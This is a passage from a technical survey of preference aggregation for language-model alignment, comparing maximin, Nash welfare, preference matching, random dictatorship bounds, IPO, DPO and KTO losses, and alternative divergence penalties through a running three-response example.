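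In the running example, suppose the minority feels strongly and the policy gives A with probability a and B otherwise. It never gives C because everyone prefers B to C. The majority's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5a and the minority's is 1 − a. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at a = 1/3, which gives each group 2/3.

Nash welfare is a milder alternative. It maximises the product of people's utilities or, equivalently, the average of their logarithms, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. It shares a name with NLHF but has no special connection to it. The next table compares these objectives applied to each group's expected utility, with the majority's utility first.

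| Objective | Policy and utilities, strong minority feelings | Policy and utilities, mild minority feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B always: 0.5 and 1 | A always: 1 and 0 |
| Nash welfare | A 10%, B 90%: 0.55 and 0.9 | A 10%, B 90%: 0.55 and 0.27 |
| Highest minimum | A 33%, B 67%: 0.67 and 0.67 | B always: 0.5 and 0.3 |

Nash welfare chooses the same policy in both columns, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a constant multiplies the product by that constant for every policy. Maximizing the minimum utility, however, can give a different policy when the scale changes. When the minority's preferences are mild, it gets at most 0.3 from any response and is the worse-off group under every policy, so this rule chooses the policy that gives the minority as much as possible.

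Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, also consider subtracting α times the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. When feelings are mild, B then scores higher than A once α exceeds about 0.35.

Group-robust preference optimisation, introduced by Ramesh and colleagues in 2024, applies the minimax idea to the training loss. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also belongs to an unrelated reinforcement learning method.) The policy receives a group label with each prompt, and training solves

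$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{k}\;\mathcal{L}^{\text{DPO}}_k(\pi),$$

where the loss for group k is the average DPO loss on its comparisons. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses. Brodkey and colleagues object that this controls the largest loss but not how far each group is from its own best result. If one group is evenly split on every pair, its loss can't fall below 0.69. A group that agrees 90% of the time could reach 0.33, but the objective is satisfied if its loss stays anywhere below 0.69. A high loss can therefore mean that a group is internally divided, not that the model serves it badly.

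### Why one anonymous comparison is not enough

Suppose response y gives everyone a utility of 2, while z gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose y. Half the population prefers each response, by the same margin, so the comparisons would be the same if the utilities of y and z were swapped, and the data can't show which response treats people equally. An even split could also come from a population that is indifferent between the two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related problem that a forced choice between two responses can hide answers such as "no preference", which then look like disagreement.

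Ge and colleagues show that, in a linear model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Each person has a vector of weights θ of length 1, and their utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. Developers can ask for comparisons in every direction of feature space, and each answer gives a direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. If one person answered questions in all directions, the average of these answers would be proportional to their θ, because the parts perpendicular to θ would cancel. Averaging over many people who each answer one random question therefore gives a vector proportional to the average θ, which is all one needs to find the response with the highest average utility.

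This is consistent with the lower bound on distortion because the model assumes more. It gives every θ a length of 1, which fixes how strongly each person cares overall, and comparisons alone don't determine that. But average utility doesn't measure how much utilities differ between people. If half the population has weights θ and the other half −θ, people split evenly on every question, whatever θ is. All responses then have the same average utility, but some divide people sharply and others hardly at all, and one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish them.

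Knowing everyone's group wouldn't fully solve the problem for MaxMin-RLHF or Nash welfare either, because a Bradley-Terry fit leaves an additive constant in each group's rewards undetermined. Adding 0.5 to all the utilities of the strongly feeling minority changes none of its choices, but it raises the probability of A under the highest-minimum objective from 1/3 to 2/3. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version. Under weak regularity conditions, a way of combining individual rewards can rank responses identically for every set of rewards consistent with people's preferences only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The minimum and the product aren't affine, so developers who want to use them must decide what counts as zero for each group.

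### Richer answers

In the linear model, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of θ. The two answers show which preferences go together. In the population split between θ and −θ, people who choose one way on a question along that axis always choose the same way on a second such question, which reveals the axis on which the two groups disagree. Estimating finer details of the distribution takes more people when each answers only two questions than when each answers more.

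A single graded comparison also works if people report whether their preference is strong and developers can control how different the two responses are. Ge and colleagues prove this for almost every threshold at which a preference counts as strong, and note that many datasets already record preference strength. The two-comparison method requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Developers often discard this information, and published datasets tend not to include it.

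Showing people three responses at once, called ternary feedback, helps in a similar way. An and Du report that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend it because pairwise answers can mix up groups with different preferences. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that choices of the best of three reveal how people's rewards for different responses are correlated, which pairwise choices cannot. For example, best-of-three choices distinguish the two populations described earlier whose win rates are all 50%. Nobody picks B in the population where it is everyone's middle choice, while half the people pick it in the other. Developers need to analyse these choices with a model that allows rewards to be correlated, to avoid the vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues found.

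None of these questions would settle the running example by itself. Everyone's complete rankings of A, B and C are the same whether the minority feels strongly or mildly, so without noise, further comparisons of the three add no information. A developer needs some measure of how strongly people feel, or an assumption that replaces it, such as that every θ has the same length.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose measuring the intensity of preferences by how quickly people choose. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. Evidence for the two options accumulates as a random walk whose average speed, or drift, is the difference in the person's utility between them. The person chooses one option when the walk reaches +b and the other when it reaches −b. Strong preferences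 therefore produce quick decisions. The choices alone, without their timing, follow a Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b.

Their estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages over people. For very quick answers the weight is close to b divided by the time, so a choice made in half the time counts about twice as much. This weighted average equals the population's average utility difference whatever the mix of preferences, even with one anonymous answer per person. Developers can estimate b from the response times. With linear utilities and unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1. In the earlier example of the chatbot that mentions a grant, the few students who gain 20 units would tend to choose much faster than the many users who lose 1, so the weighted average would reflect the sizes of the gains and losses.

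There is little evidence from real people. Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They fitted preferences to each person separately, averaged them, and compared each method's estimate with that average using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The new estimator reached about 0.998, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both are very close to the target, which itself came from Bradley-Terry fits.

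Comparing two long answers is also a different task, in which reading may take most of the time. The model assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a cautious annotator would look like someone with a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so nobody can yet run the test on them.

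## Representing opinions in proportion

A developer who can't measure how strongly people feel could let the model's answers vary in proportion to people's opinions instead of looking for the single best answer. This goal has several versions, which lead to different policies in the running example.

| What the policy matches | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choice probabilities | 33% | 55% | 12% |
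| Shares of first choices | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Pairwise win rates, using a mixture of two policies | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| No particular target, but several responses (NLHF at τ = 0.1) | 55% | 41% | 4% |

A policy matches Bradley-Terry probabilities if it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's fitted reward. C gets 12% even though everyone prefers B to C, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit this population. A policy matches first choices if each response's probability equals the share of people who like it best. A mixture matches the win rates if, for every pair of responses y and z, the share of its components that rank y over z equals P(y over z). Here one component always gives the majority's favourite and the other the minority's. NLHF isn't designed to meet any of these targets. Its policy at τ = 0.1 resembles the first-choice shares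 by coincidence, and a lower τ moves nearly all the probability to A.

If people's rankings follow a Luce model, the Bradley-Terry probabilities equal the shares of people who rank each response first. But if people share the same tastes and their answers differ only by mistake, a policy that matches the answers also gives responses that nobody prefers.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for training that leaves minority preferences with almost no probability. Maximising reward without a penalty causes this because a response that 51% of people prefer gets a slightly higher reward, and the policy then gives it all the probability. The KL penalty prevents total collapse but doesn't restore the right proportions, because the trained policy also depends on the penalty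 weight τ and the reference policy's probabilities. With two responses, y and z, the trained policy generally matches people's preferences only if τ = 1 and the reference policy makes both equally likely. Suppose 40% of people prefer y, but the reference policy gives y 90% of the time and z 10%. After training, the policy gives y 86% of the time at τ = 1 and 14% at τ = 0.1. Some τ between these values would give y 40% of the time, but the same τ would give the wrong proportions for other pairs.

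Reference policies are far from uniform. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually made one response far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word) and so tends to fall exponentially with length. But a long answer can also be worded in far more ways than a short one, so comparing the probabilities of exact texts may exaggerate how much opinion disappears.

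### A penalty that matches the reward model

Xiao and colleagues look for a term R that depends only on a response's probability and makes the matching policy optimal. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+R(\pi(y))\big].$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y)R′(π(y)) is the same for every response. Under the matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this shows that the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

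$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so dropping them doesn't change which policy is optimal. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Training therefore has to maximise expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

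This objective fails when applied directly to text because it treats every string of tokens as a candidate, and nearly all strings are gibberish that the reward model was never trained to score. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, was about 2,344 after training with the entropy term and about 7 after standard training.

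Even among sensible answers, the entropy term gives each wording its own share of probability, so it favours answers that can be worded in many ways. Inclusive learning also favours them, but the usual KL penalty does not.

To keep the text readable, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability is at least α, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. The policy then matches the reward model among the responses above the threshold. In their experiments, α is between 0.1 and 0.5. Hardly any complete response is that likely, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens, and the theorem, which covers complete responses, doesn't directly apply to them.

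The paper's test uses KL divergence to compare the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses with the reward model's preference between them. With the original reward scale, the modified training reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Both policies were still far from matching the reward model. For comparison, a policy that made both responses equally likely would score 0.22 on a pair that the reward model splits 80 to 20. The Llama model's average response also grew from 108 tokens to 254. Because the test measures agreement with the reward model, it can't show whether the policy matches people's preferences.

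### When no distribution matches every pair

In their 2025 paper on majority-based losses, Xiao and colleagues prove that a distribution can match every win rate only if the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. No distribution can do so in the running example, because A would need odds of 55 to 45 against both B and C. That would make B and C equally likely, but everyone prefers B to C.

For other populations, Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching. The developer divides people into groups that each fit the Bradley-Terry model, finds each group's matching distribution, and averages these distributions by group size. The result can depend on how the developer draws the groups, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. If the developer treats everyone as one group, every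 pairwise win rate is 50%, so each response gets a third of the probability. If the developer treats the two halves as separate groups, A and C get half each and B gets nothing.

As a practical approximation, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the share of people who rank each response first. The division into two groups gives exactly these shares. They also show how to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the fitted rewards reproduce a chosen distribution, but the developer must know that distribution beforehand.

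### Why a game can't produce the match

The theorem of Shi and colleagues on matching in games covers any target policy π\* that gives every response positive probability. It has three premises:

- For two different responses y and z, the payoff is f(π\*(y)/π\*(z)), where f is a smooth function that depends on neither the target nor the number of responses.
- Every response earns the same fixed payoff against itself, again whatever the target and the number of responses.
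- The target must be the only equilibrium.

No payoff satisfies all three conditions for every target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities, so the theorem rules out every payoff that is a smooth function of the win rate.

If the equilibrium is unique, the opponent must be indifferent between all responses, and this must remain true when the target shifts slightly from one response to another. With five or more responses, this requirement restricts f(x) to a combination of log x, a constant and 1/x. The log x term breaks the indifference whenever the target probabilities differ, and the 1/x term preserves it only if the payoff against oneself changes with the number of responses. That leaves a constant payoff, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

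Dropping one of the theorem's premises makes matching possible. Shi and colleagues give a payoff that achieves matching if the developer knows the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem also does not cover games with an added penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the game with log-odds payoffs reduces to ordinary reward maximisation, so adding the entropy term with weight 1 gives the matching policy.

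### Estimating first choices from comparisons

Random dictatorship returns the favourite response of a randomly drawn person, so each response's probability equals its share of first choices. Nobody gains by naming a false favourite, because a person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and the rule then returns the response they named. The rule ignores everything below first place, so it never returns a compromise that everyone ranks second.

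Win rates alone don't determine the first-choice shares, so no method that uses only win rates can implement random dictatorship. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore look for upper limits. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every other response, so the share of such people can't exceed y's lowest win rate,

$$u(y)=\min_{z\ne y}P(y\text{ over }z).$$

Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to u(y). In the running example, the limits u(y) are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. They add up to one, so they must equal the true shares, and the policy is the same as random dictatorship. When the population is split evenly between two opposite rankings of three responses, every limit is 0.5 and each response gets probability 1/3, although the true shares are 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

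Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers y to z, the policy favours y.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response gets at least a fraction α of its first-choice share, where α is positive but may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if a share w of people rank y first, they can't raise y's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting their preferences.

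The Borda rule and maximal lotteries fail both of the last two properties. For the method of Kim and colleagues, α is at least one divided by the sum of the limits, so a developer can compute a guarantee from the data. This guarantee is 2/3 for the population with opposite rankings. No method that uses only win rates can guarantee an α above 2/m for every population with m responses. The limit on manipulation is loose, since it would let a group of 10% push its favourite to 55%. Under a sharper bound, u/(u + 1 − w), neither group in the running example could gain anything.

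Duplicates remain a problem. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, which appears in ten wordings, and people are evenly split between any two of the wordings. Each wording then has a limit of 0.5, while a single answer of the other kind has a limit of 0.4. The policy gives the popular kind 93% of the time, whereas random dictatorship would give it 60% of the time.

Proportional alignment also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because giving a Condorcet winner all the probability leaves none for other people's favourite responses. Kim and colleagues compromise by making π(y) proportional to u(y)exp(s·u(y)), where s controls how strongly the policy favours the leading response. In the running example, A's probability is 55% at s = 0 and 77% at s = 10, and approaches 100% as s grows. In the limit, the method chooses the response with the best worst-case head-to-head result, which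 is always the Condorcet winner if there is one.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by dividing the probability a method gave each film by the share of people who ranked it first, then taking the lowest ratio. They measured usefulness by the win rate against a film chosen uniformly at random. Standard training and NLHF had win rates of about 78% and 77%, both with zero proportionality. The new method had a win rate of 60% and proportionality of 0.49 at s = 0, and it reached the win rate of standard training only when proportionality fell to zero. The estimated limits on the films' first-choice shares averaged 0.19, so they added up to about 3.8, while the true shares add up to one. Kim and colleagues call these estimates meaningfully tight, but the estimates guarantee a proportionality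 of only about 0.26.

When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training and 1.2 under NLHF. At s = 1, the gain was 0.09 points.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences. One task asked for a favourite colour out of ten, and in the others, groups wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rates below are against the original model.

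| Task | New method at s = 0: win rate | New method: proportionality | DPO: win rate | DPO: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

On the colour task, the method lowered the win rate by 24 points, and the worst-represented colour still got only 9% of its proportional share. The differences on the expertise task are too small to mean much, particularly since GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

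### Ensembles of rewards

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern and three co-authors instead train several reward models, each with its own policy. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and z, the share of its rewards that favour y over z equals the share of people who do. The method doesn't require annotators' identities or predefined groups. In the running example, a reward that ranks A over B over C with weight 0.55 and one that ranks B over C over A with weight 0.45 form a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

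An ensemble of order 1/ε rewards is enough for an average calibration error of ε. Random sampling suggests why so few are needed. Suppose an ensemble has one reward for each of k randomly chosen people. For any pair of options, the share of rewards favoring one option differs from the share of the population favoring it by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards keep the typical error within 10 percentage points, however large the population is. The paper also proves that developers can learn a calibrated ensemble from a limited number of comparisons, and that removing extreme outliers leaves it nearly calibrated.

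A calibrated ensemble may not represent people's first choices in proportion, because win rates don't determine what share of people rank each answer first. Two calibrated ensembles can have different favourites, so sampling from one would give users different answers than sampling from the other.

As alternatives to sampling, Halpern and colleagues mention showing the user several answers, combining them into a consensus statement, or choosing the policy closest to the user's stated preference. Showing several answers avoids giving people different advice by chance. Choosing by stated preference could serve both groups in the running example, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

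### Harmful and mistaken opinions

One objection to proportionality is that some opinions don't deserve a share. If 80% of annotators know the right answer to a medical question, a proportional policy gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, while majority rule always gives the right one. A proportional policy also reproduces ordinary mistakes as often as they appear in the data.

Defenders reply that proportionality was never meant for such questions. Xiao and colleagues (2024) require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* similarly separates safety, where a shared standard may exist, from matters on which cultures and beliefs differ. This answers the medical example, but someone still has to decide which questions call for proportionality, and people often disagree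 about whether a question is a matter of fact, safety or taste. A developer who decides this makes the most important choice before any aggregation begins.

Leaving out extreme rewards gives limited protection against harmful opinions, because it can exclude a harmless opinion for being unusual and keep a dangerous misconception that is common in the ensemble. Raising s in the method of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness, because it reduces an unpopular response's share whether or not the response is harmful.

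A more direct solution is to exclude unacceptable responses first and divide the probability among the rest. The restricted version of preference matching allows this, since its theorem holds for any set of permitted responses, not just those above a probability threshold. Developers would still need a separate standard for what is acceptable, but they would need one under majority rule too, because it gives a harmful answer every time if 60% of annotators favour it.

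Even when every opinion is legitimate, proportional sampling gives fewer users their favourite answer than always giving the majority's answer. In the running example, a user drawn at random from the same population gets their favourite answer 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% if the model always gives A. The minority gains, but many of the B answers go to people who wanted A. The argument for sampling is therefore that it gives each group's favourite a fair chance, or that it exposes users to more views, not that it satisfies more people.

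Sometimes a user needs to know how opinions are divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether customers favour one by 90 to 10 or the other by 80 to 20. A model that sampled one preference would help little with that decision. The model could instead report the split, which would also let it describe a mistaken or harmful opinion without recommending it.

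## Other loss functions and other penalties than KL

Preference matching keeps the usual reward model and changes the penalty. A developer can also keep the penalty and change the loss used to learn rewards from comparisons. The loss determines which response gets the highest reward, and the penalty determines how strongly the policy favours it. DPO and related methods combine the two in one formula, so it is easy to attribute a problem to one when the other causes it.

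### Turning win rates into rewards

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose an objective that starts from the win rates instead of a Bradley-Terry model. Let μ be the distribution from which developers sample responses for comparison, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases. The ΨPO objective is

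$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,g(y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad g(y)=\sum_z \mu(z)\,\Psi\big(P(y\text{ over }z)\big).$$

Here g replaces the reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(g/τ). The choice of Ψ determines the voting rule. If Ψ is a step function that depends only on which response the majority prefers, g counts majority wins, as the Copeland rule does. If Ψ leaves the win rate unchanged, g(y) is the Borda score of y. The games that Shi and colleagues study also use Ψ, but each policy in them plays against another policy that can adapt. In ΨPO the opponent is the fixed distribution μ, so their consistency theorems don't apply.

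If Ψ turns win rates into log odds and the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, g(y) equals r(y) plus a constant, so ΨPO has the same solution as standard training and DPO.

The running example doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Everyone prefers B to C, so the log odds of B against C are infinite, and the log-odds policy always chooses B, however large τ is. The Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes is finite and gives B a probability of 55% at τ = 1. The log-odds objective is therefore a poor guide to how DPO behaves when a population violates the Bradley-Terry model.

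An example in the paper makes this distinction less clear. Of four responses, the first beats the second 99% of the time but beats the third and fourth only 25% of the time each, while the fourth beats every other response 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO picks the first response at τ = 0.1. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this can't be the minimum of the DPO loss, because the fourth response has the higher Borda score, 0.69 to 0.50. The fourth also comes out ahead under the log-odds objective, with an average of 0.82 to 0.60. The reported choice presumably comes from the way the experiment sampled or trained. A small change in the preferences would reverse the log-odds ranking, though. If the first response beat the second 99.9% of the time, its average log-odds would rise to 1.18, while its Borda score would hardly change.

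DPO fails when one response wins all its comparisons. Suppose there are two responses, y and z, and 80% of people prefer y. Three random annotators will all choose y 51% of the time, and the DPO loss then keeps falling as the probability of z goes to zero, whatever the KL coefficient τ is. DPO has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the fitted difference in reward between y and z finite.

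### IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is ΨPO with Ψ(t) = t. Its reward lies between 0 and 1, so a unanimous vote can't overwhelm the penalty. Using the identity also has a practical advantage. A single vote, counted as 0 or 1, is an unbiased estimate of a win rate, but a curved function of a single vote is not an unbiased estimate of the same function of the win rate. IPO can therefore learn from individual votes. For a comparison in which someone chose y⁺ over y⁻, its loss is

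$$\left(s(y^+)-s(y^-)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Each vote pulls the gap towards the finite target 1/(2τ), and votes in opposite directions pull against each other. For one pair on its own, the best gap is (2P − 1)/(2τ), where P is the share who prefer y. With more responses, setting the derivative for s(y) to zero gives

$$s(y)-\sum_z\mu(z)s(z)=\frac1\tau\Big(\sum_z\mu(z)P(y\text{ over }z)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

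The log of a response's probability relative to the reference policy therefore rises in proportion to its Borda score. DPO guarantees only the order.

With uniform sampling, the Borda scores in the running example are 0.53 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.32 for C, if a response compared with itself counts as a tie. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, IPO gives A 34%, B 38% and C 27%. At τ = 0.1, the figures are 23%, 74% and 3%. DPO would give B more than 99% at τ = 0.1, so IPO needs a much smaller τ to favor B as strongly. IPO also weights a rise in a win rate from 99% to 100% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, whereas the rise from 99% to 100% is infinite in log odds.

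IPO's outcome still depends on which responses developers sample. If C made up less than 10% of the samples, A would come first, as under the Bradley-Terry fit. If the policy keeps supplying the samples, μ becomes π, and the optimum satisfies the NLHF equation. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) credits this result to earlier work, which showed that training with the IPO loss on fresh comparisons amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. In the running example at τ = 0.1, switching from stored to fresh data raises A's probability from 23% to 55%, and A overtakes B.

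### Which losses preserve the Borda order

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places IPO and DPO in a larger family. It treats fitting a reward as a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two responses the annotator chose. Statisticians have many losses for this task, each a function ℓ of the reward gap t, which is the chosen response's reward minus the other's. Replacing the rewards with τ log(π/π_ref) turns each loss into a direct method like DPO. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives the main part of sequence likelihood calibration. (The paper's KL weight for IPO is twice the τ used above.) Raheja and Pochhi call this family ΨPO, but ΨPO is a different construction, because Ψ transforms win rates and ℓ transforms reward gaps.

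The proof of the Borda theorem shows which of these losses keep the Borda order. With a separate reward for each response, the derivative of the total loss is zero for y when

$$\sum_z\mu(z)\Big[P(y\text{ over }z)\,\big(\ell'(t)+\ell'(-t)\big)-\ell'(-t)\Big]=0,\qquad t=r(y)-r(z).$$

If ℓ′(t) + ℓ′(−t) is the same for every t, it factors out of the sum, and the fit depends on the win rates only through the Borda scores. For a convex loss, a higher Borda score then requires a higher reward. The condition is equivalent to ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) being linear in t. It holds for the logistic loss, where the difference is −t, and for the squared loss, where it is −4t. When the condition fails, the fit gives some win rates more weight than others.

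The difference appears in variants of the running example where a share m of people rank A over B over C, the rest rank B over C over A, and all three pairs are compared equally often.

| Loss | ℓ(t) | Majority needed to put A ahead of B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−t)) | 66.7% |
| Squared (IPO) | (t − 1)² | 66.7% |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 70.7% |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | log(1 + e^(1−t)) | 64.3% |
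| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 66.7%, with a tie between 50% and 66.7% |

The exponential loss and the logistic loss with a margin can both disagree with the Borda ranking. With a 69% majority, A has the highest Borda score, but the exponential loss puts B first. The logistic loss with a margin puts A first with a 65% majority, although B has the highest Borda score. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses a margin of this kind, drops the reference policy, and divides each response's log-probability by its length to counter the advantage of long answers. For the 55% majority in the running example, the hinge loss gives A and B equal rewards and C a reward lower by 1. Once a response leads by 1, a larger lead doesn't reduce the hinge loss further, so a unanimous preference for B over C doesn't help B as much.

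The differences shrink when opinion is split almost evenly on every pair. Tang and colleagues expand a smooth loss around a gap of zero and show that it behaves like the squared loss there. Such a loss therefore ranks responses approximately by Borda score if the fitted gaps are small.

Some losses also use the strength of a preference. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) describes generalised Bradley-Terry models, in which an annotator gives a number c, for example between −1 and 1, for how much better y is than z. The loss has the form Φ(t) − ct, where Φ is a convex function that depends on the model. By the same derivative argument, the fit ranks responses by their average grade against their opponents. Suppose that in the running example the majority grades every preference at full strength and the minority grades every preference at 0.2. A's average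 grades against the other two responses then add up to 0.92 and B's to 0.18, so A comes first. If everyone uses full strength, B wins by 0.9 to 0.2, as under Borda. The ranking is reliable only to the extent that people use the scale in the same way.

### Labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses that people label good or bad, so it needs no comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi explain that it applies a different loss function to each label, following the finding in prospect theory that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The most similar voting rule is approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

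In its standard form, KTO measures how far a response's log-probability has moved relative to a baseline, and applies a logistic curve to the result. If a share a of people call a response good, its average loss, apart from a constant, is

$$-\big(a\,w_+-(1-a)\,w_-\big)\,\sigma(u),$$

where u is the scaled change in log-probability and w₊ and w₋ are the weights on good and bad labels. With the baseline held fixed, training pushes u up if a·w₊ exceeds (1 − a)·w₋ and down if it doesn't. With equal weights, any response that most people call good should rise, and any other should fall.

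The result in the running example depends on where people draw the line between good and bad responses, which their rankings don't show. If everyone calls only their favourite good, the approval rates are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, so only A should rise. If everyone calls their top two good, the rates are 55%, 100% and 45%, so B has the most approval. A developer can avoid this question by creating the labels from comparisons, marking every winner good and every loser bad. A response's approval rate is then its average win rate, which is again the Borda score.

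### Replacing the KL penalty

The KL divergence is one of many f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

for a convex function f. Taking f(x) = x log x gives the KL penalty. To find the policy that maximises expected reward minus τ times this penalty, consider moving a little probability from one response to another. At the optimum this gains nothing, so r(y) − τf′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the same constant λ for every response with positive probability. Solving for the policy gives

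$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\tau}\right),$$

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For KL, the inverse of f′ is an exponential, which gives the usual formula. For the chi-squared penalty, with f(x) = ½(x − 1)², it is a straight line:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\;1+\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\tau}\right).$$

Since f is convex, f′ never decreases, so no penalty of this kind can reverse the ranking of responses by how much training raises or lowers their probabilities relative to the reference policy. Standard training puts B ahead of A in the running example, and a different penalty won't put A ahead of B. The next table shows the results of applying four penalties to the Bradley-Terry rewards from that example (0, 0.53 and −0.99), with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1.

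| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), the usual one | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Chi-squared | 38% | 56% | 5% |
| KL plus chi-squared | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| KL(π_ref‖π), with the policies swapped | 29% | 55% | 16% |

The same τ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so comparing them at equal τ is partly a matter of convention. Without the factor of ½ in its definition, the chi-squared penalty would leave C at 19% instead of 5%. The shapes of the formulas matter more, because the KL penalty's exponential never reaches zero, whereas the chi-squared penalty's straight line does. If two responses start out equally likely, 55% of people prefer the first, and τ = 0.1, the KL penalty leaves the second response with a probability of 12%, and the chi-squared penalty leaves it with zero.

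The chi-squared penalty allows much smaller relative increases than KL in the probability of responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If all rewards lie within a range R, no response can become more than 1 + R/τ times as likely as under the reference policy. For KL the limit is exp(R/τ). With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

### Responses that the data barely cover

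The reward model is least reliable for rare responses, because few comparisons include them. Training can then raise the probability of a response that the reward model overrates, which is called overoptimisation. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this when the data are limited, and propose χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) as a remedy.

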